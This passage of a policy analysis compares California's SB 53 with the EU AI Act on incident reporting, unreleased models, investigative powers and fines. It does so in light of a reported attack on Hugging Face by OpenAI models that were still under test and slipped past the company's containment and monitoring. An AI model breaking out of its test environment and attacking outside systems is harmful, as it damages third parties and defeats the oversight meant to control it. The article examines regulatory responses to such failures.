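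In 2024 Newsom vetoed a related bill, SB 1047, which would have required companies to be able to shut down their models and to undergo annual outside audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

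A shutdown power could apply to a model that a company is only testing, whereas a European sales ban could not. But it would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because neither the state nor OpenAI knew in time that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI could already stop its own tests, and failed to do so after an alert in June. Independent checks on containment and monitoring would address that failure more directly. Two recent California laws could supply the people to carry out these checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

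### How California's rules compare with the EU's

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Disputed, because the Act excludes research and testing before release | Covered if trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
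| What the authority can demand | Documents, answers and access to the model | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments |
| Maximum sanction | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's law is clearer than the EU's on unreleased models. SB 53 has no research exemption, so OpenAI could not avoid it by arguing that it never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage. The state would still need to learn from OpenAI how much computing was used to train that model, to establish whether it exceeds the law's threshold. California also avoids the EU's timing problem, because its penalties were available from January 2026, before any of the known break-ins.

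The deadlines matter less than the definitions of an incident. OpenAI appears to have contacted the Commission about Hugging Face well within both deadlines. The EU's definition includes serious harm to property without setting a minimum amount, while California's requires injuries, a catastrophe or deception that makes a catastrophe more likely. The AI Office is therefore more likely than California to receive a report about a break-in that injures nobody.

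The EU can also demand much more. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a model or require further documents. Bonta issued his subpoena under his general powers, and he has to go to court if a company gives an inadequate answer, whereas the Commission can itself fine a company for an incomplete one. Now that California has sued, however, it can use the court process to obtain internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath.

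The EU can fine OpenAI far more than California can for a single violation of SB 53. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so an EU fine based on that year could reach about $390 million. California would have to prove hundreds of SB 53 violations, at up to $1 million each, to reach a similar total. Its lawsuit under the Unfair Competition Law is therefore probably a greater financial threat to the company than SB 53 penalties.
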